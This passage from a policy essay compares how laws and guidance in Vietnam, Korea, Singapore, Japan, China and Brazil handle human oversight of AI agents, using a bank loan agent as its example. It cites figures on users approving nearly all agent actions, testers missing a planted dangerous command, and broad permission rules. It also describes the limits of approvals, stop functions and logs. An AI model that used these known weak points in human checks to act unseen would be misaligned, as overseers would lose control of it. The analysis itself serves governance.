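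Experienced users also interrupted more. People with around ten sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Not every interruption was a safety check. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% of the time because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

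Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

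An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it was announcing that the check would replace most approval requests by default. The testers also had less to lose than an employee would, because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, the drop in the testers' performance over a session fits the earlier evidence on baggage screening. If one of our agent's 600 daily actions were dangerous, an officer who performed like the testers after 50 requests would approve it on 19 days out of 20.

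The experiment suggests that laws that reward human approval may favor a less effective check. A bank that replaced its tired officer with an automated check might catch far more dangerous actions, but under Vietnam's high-risk list only the officer counts as a human check. The programmer Willison accepts that the automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it would still let 11% of dangerous commands through. A bank could use both: software would screen all 600 actions, and the officer would decide on those the software blocked. She would then see fewer requests, and a larger share of them would deserve refusal.

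These figures come from one company's users, mostly programmers, who can run a program to see whether it works. A bank has no similar test for whether it was right to refuse somebody an extension. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift from approval to monitoring may be slower where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it.

### Goal, plan or single action

Most of these laws regulate "decisions", and an agent's work involves decisions at several levels. A bank, for example, might set the goal of clearing the day's applications. The agent then plans how to handle each application and takes perhaps a dozen actions to carry out that plan. A person could approve the goal, the plan or the individual actions.

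Approving the goal takes almost no time but gives the user very little control, while approving each action would take five hours. Approving the plan seems a sensible middle option, and the data gives it some support. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans they saw but only 3% of requests for single actions. This suggests that people at least read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they judge them well, because a plan contains more to disagree with and a user may reject one over a matter of taste.

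The term "decision" causes a different problem for the applicant. Suppose the agent asks her for a tax record, gives her two days to send it, and closes the file when nothing arrives. She doesn't get the loan, but no step in the log is labelled a refusal, so the bank might argue that it never decided on her application. A court should reject that argument because closing the file had the same effect on her as a refusal. But the bank could make it more easily under a definition based on a system's final output, which is why a definition based on effects suits agents better.

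Vietnam avoids part of this problem by regulating acts as well as decisions, so people must be able to change the two-day deadline. Korea avoids it by regulating the system. Brazil's bill gives a right to human review of decisions only, so it is the most vulnerable to disputes about at what point the decision was made.

### Standing authorisation

A bank customer might authorise an agent once and let it make payments for a year. On a literal reading, this counts as human approval because she consented in advance, though she may not have known what she was consenting to.

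Circular 53 regulates such authorisations in unusual detail. Before an AI system may make automatic payments, the bank and the customer must sign an agreement that specifies the permitted types of transaction, the limits per payment and per day, how long the agreement lasts, and when the bank will suspend it. If the customer signs electronically, the bank must identify them with biometrics and at least one other method. The customer may end the agreement at any time, and the bank must provide a tool to suspend or revoke the authorisation, according to Tuoi Tre News.

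The circular also implies that this agreement isn't the human approval that takes a system off the high-risk list. Every automatic payment requires an agreement, so if the agreement counted as approval, no payment system could be high-risk and the thresholds would be pointless. Although the customer's signature makes the payment lawful, the bank still needs its own human check to avoid the heavier duties.

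That seems right for large payments, but treating every standing authorisation as worthless would go too far. A customer who lets an agent pay a fixed instalment to a named lender each month knows nearly everything about the payment in advance, while one who lets it "manage my repayments" knows very little. A reasonable test is whether the authorisation describes the action closely enough for the customer to have foreseen it.

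People don't naturally write narrow authorisations. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a standing rule that allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. These users were programmers, who should have understood what such rules permit. Bank customers would probably be less careful if the law let them sign whatever they liked, which is a good reason for the circular to dictate what the agreement contains.

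The Chinese words for "agent" suggest two ways of thinking about human control. DigiChina explains that some terms use 代理 (*dàilǐ*), a representative who acts for someone else, while 智能体 (*zhìnéngtǐ*), the word used in the May 2026 Opinions, stresses an autonomous entity. If an agent is like a representative, what matters is what its principal authorised. If it is an autonomous system, earlier approval seems a poor reason to assume that anyone controls what it does now.

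### Actions that nobody can undo

People can override some of our agent's actions more fully than others. The officer can restore the old repayment terms in the bank's records, although the borrower may already have spent the money she thought she had saved. The officer can't unsend a request for documents, but a mistaken one usually does little harm. She may have only seconds to stop a payment to another bank.

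Irreversible actions seem to be rare overall. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. At that rate, about five of our agent's 600 actions would be irreversible. But nearly half of the sample was software engineering, and the company couldn't see what happened to an action afterwards. If all 20 of our agent's payments went to other banks, over 3% of its actions would be irreversible.

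The power to override these actions is useful only before they take effect. The bank can have a person approve them, or it can hold each payment for an hour so that someone can cancel it. A delay takes less staff time, but it works only if somebody checks the queue.

Vietnam's daily maximum instead limits how much each customer can lose, but not the total an agent can move. A fault affecting 1,000 individual customers could still let an agent move up to 100 billion dong (about $3.8 million) in a day without exceeding anyone's maximum. The bank would need its own limit on the total and a rule that stops the agent when payments suddenly rise.

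### When one agent calls another

Suppose the bank's agent gets a valuation of an applicant's flat from a valuation company's agent, the figure is far too low, and the bank's agent refuses the loan. Vietnam's National Assembly defined a deployer as an organisation that uses an AI system "under their control" in its professional work. The bank controls its own agent but not the valuation company's, so the valuation company is the deployer of the valuation agent. The bank only receives that agent's output, so it is probably the agent's "user".

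This leaves a gap in human control, because each company can comply with the law while no person sees the whole chain. Users have no duty to make intervention possible, and nobody at the bank can stop or correct the valuer's agent. The valuation company could, but it may not know that its figure led to a refusal.

The compensation rules work somewhat better. If the bank has to compensate someone for damage caused by a high-risk agent, it may seek reimbursement from "relevant parties", which could include the valuer. Under Circular 53, according to Tuoi Tre News, a bank can't rely on third parties' results or the AI system's autonomy to reduce its responsibility unless the law provides an exemption. The customer therefore doesn't need to work out whose agent made the mistake, even if four companies' agents took part.

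The law also assumes that a person chooses to connect two systems. Under Article 10(2), if an integration creates a new or higher risk, the deployer must work with the provider to reclassify the system. Viet An Law warns start-ups that building on another company's model can have this effect. The rule works well for an engineer who signs a contract with a supplier, but poorly for an agent that finds and calls a new valuation service by itself. The simplest solution is to let the agent call only services on a list that a person has approved, so that adding a service is again a human decision.

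In Korea, each company has to provide its own supervisor. If the bank and the valuer both count as operators of high-impact AI, each will have a supervisor, but neither the Act nor the decree requires the two supervisors to speak to each other.

### An agent without a fixed purpose

Vietnam's duties for high-risk systems depend heavily on the system's purpose. As Nam Dương explains, the provider must state that purpose and the conditions for safe use, and the deployer must stay within the purpose and limits the provider set. This works for a scoring model, which only scores borrowers. But our agent can read documents, write messages and use the bank's software, so it could screen job applicants next week without any change to its code.

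The provider could write a very broad purpose, such as "assisting bank staff", but almost nothing would fall outside it. A very narrow purpose would make the agent much less useful, and the bank would have to go back to the provider for every new task. Decree 142 exempts foundation models themselves from classification, so the problem arises for whoever turns one into a product.

It is better to define the agent's purpose by what it can access. An agent without access to personnel files can't screen job applicants, whatever a manager asks it to do. An inspector can also check a list of permissions much more easily than a statement of intent. The decree allows this approach because it requires deployers to limit risks within their control when they find a system operating for an improper purpose. That duty begins only after someone notices the problem, but limits on permissions apply from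 the start.

### Guidance from Singapore, Japan and South Korea

Singapore's government wrote the best-known guidance specifically for AI agents. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the framework in Davos in January 2026, according to the digital ministry's press release *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The framework gives organisations recommendations but creates no new legal duties. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide.

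Under Singapore's framework, organisations should choose suitable tasks for an agent and limit its autonomy and its access to tools and data before they switch it on. They should then define "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required" (FutureCIO, *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*). For our bank, this would probably mean that a person approves the 50 actions that matter instead of all 600. Organisations largely choose the checkpoints themselves, so a bank could decide that changes to repayment terms are not significant enough to need approval.

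Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* reports that each agent should have a unique identity tied to a supervising agent or a user, and that companies should divide responsibility for security, performance and data protection in their contracts. An identity tied only to another agent doesn't identify a person, so the bank should make sure every chain of agents ends with a named employee.

In Japan and South Korea, the bank would also consult broader AI guidance, which is voluntary too. If the bank's board approved the agent's tasks and limits once, that would satisfy the Japanese guideline's call for humans to make the final decision on the scope of AI use.

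The Korean guideline for operators of high-impact AI is more practical, and its arrangement in which the system decides while a person monitors it fits our agent best. But the suggested threshold for human approval in its sample form is 1 billion won (roughly $700,000), while Vietnam legally caps an individual's automatic payments at $3,800 a day. The two figures serve different purposes, but a bank that copied the Korean threshold would let its agent make almost any ordinary customer's payment without human approval.

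### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on the bank's agent | Main weakness | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of consequential actions | Officer checks 50 actions, not 600 | Somebody must choose the 50 | Singapore (guidance); Korea's model form (guidance) |
| Spending and permission limits | Block an action before it happens | A permitted action can still be wrong | Vietnam's circular (binding); Singapore (guidance) |
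| Stop function | Prevents further actions | Leaves earlier ones in place | Vietnam's circular (binding); Korea's guideline |
| Rollback | Restores old repayment terms | Can't recover money sent elsewhere | Korea's guideline |
| Logs | Show what the agent did | Useful only if somebody reads them | Vietnam's AI law, for high-risk systems (binding) |
| Agent identities | Show whose agent acted | Prevent nothing by themselves | Singapore (guidance); China's notice on devices (recommended) |

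Spending and permission limits should come first because, unlike human reviewers, they don't become less reliable as the day goes on. But limits don't prevent a payment of 9 million dong from going to the wrong person, so the bank still needs human approval for some actions below the limit. It would do best to choose these actions by their consequences for the customer, because a criterion based on the bank's own losses would select large payments and miss a change that doubles a small borrower's instalments.

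A stop function is harder to build for an agent than for a scoring model. If the officer halts the agent after it has approved a new loan but before it has paid off the old one, the borrower may briefly owe both. Engineers therefore have to define safe stopping points or make sure that a person can finish or roll back a half-done task.

According to VnExpress, Circular 53 requires a bank to trigger the emergency cut-off after a serious incident and, if necessary, switch to manual operation. The bank then needs employees who can do the agent's work by hand, which takes much longer than approving it. A bank that had dismissed those employees could still shut the agent off, but it would have a strong reason not to, because it would lack the staff to take over the work.

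### Stretching the definitions or replacing them

One view is that existing law already covers agents. DigiChina noted in an October 2025 survey of Chinese rules that an agent fell under the rules on recommendation algorithms or generative AI if it did what those rules regulate. Vietnam's AI law is even easier to apply to agents because it defines AI systems by their varying autonomy and their effects on physical or digital environments.

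Anthropic makes a related argument that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that the test should be whether people can effectively monitor and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from fewer mandatory approvals. But its test is close to what "oversight" and "intervention" already mean in these laws, and the five-hour example also supports it.

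The opposing view is that general AI rules leave too much out. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Zhao writes that China's earlier regulations concentrated on content safety, algorithms and data protection and gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents. The gaps became more obvious as the technology developed, and Zhao writes that the 2026 documents are meant to fill them. One could go further and argue that "decision", "purpose" and "deployer" all assume a system that does one job for one organisation, so adding a chapter on agents would not solve the basic problem.

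The case for replacing the terms is persuasive for those three words but not for the whole vocabulary. Oversight and intervention concern a system in operation, and they fit an agent at least as well as a scoring model. Approval and review need something definite to apply to, and an agent's stream of actions doesn't provide that by itself. Vietnam's central bank dealt with this problem for payments, without any change to the AI law, by setting amounts, daily totals and what an authorisation must contain.

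Payments are the easy case, however, because a rule can set a threshold in dong. A monetary threshold can't determine when a two-day deadline for a tax record becomes unfair, or when a change to a hospital appointment becomes dangerous. Ministries would have to list which of these actions require human involvement, sector by sector, and revise the list whenever agents gained new capabilities.
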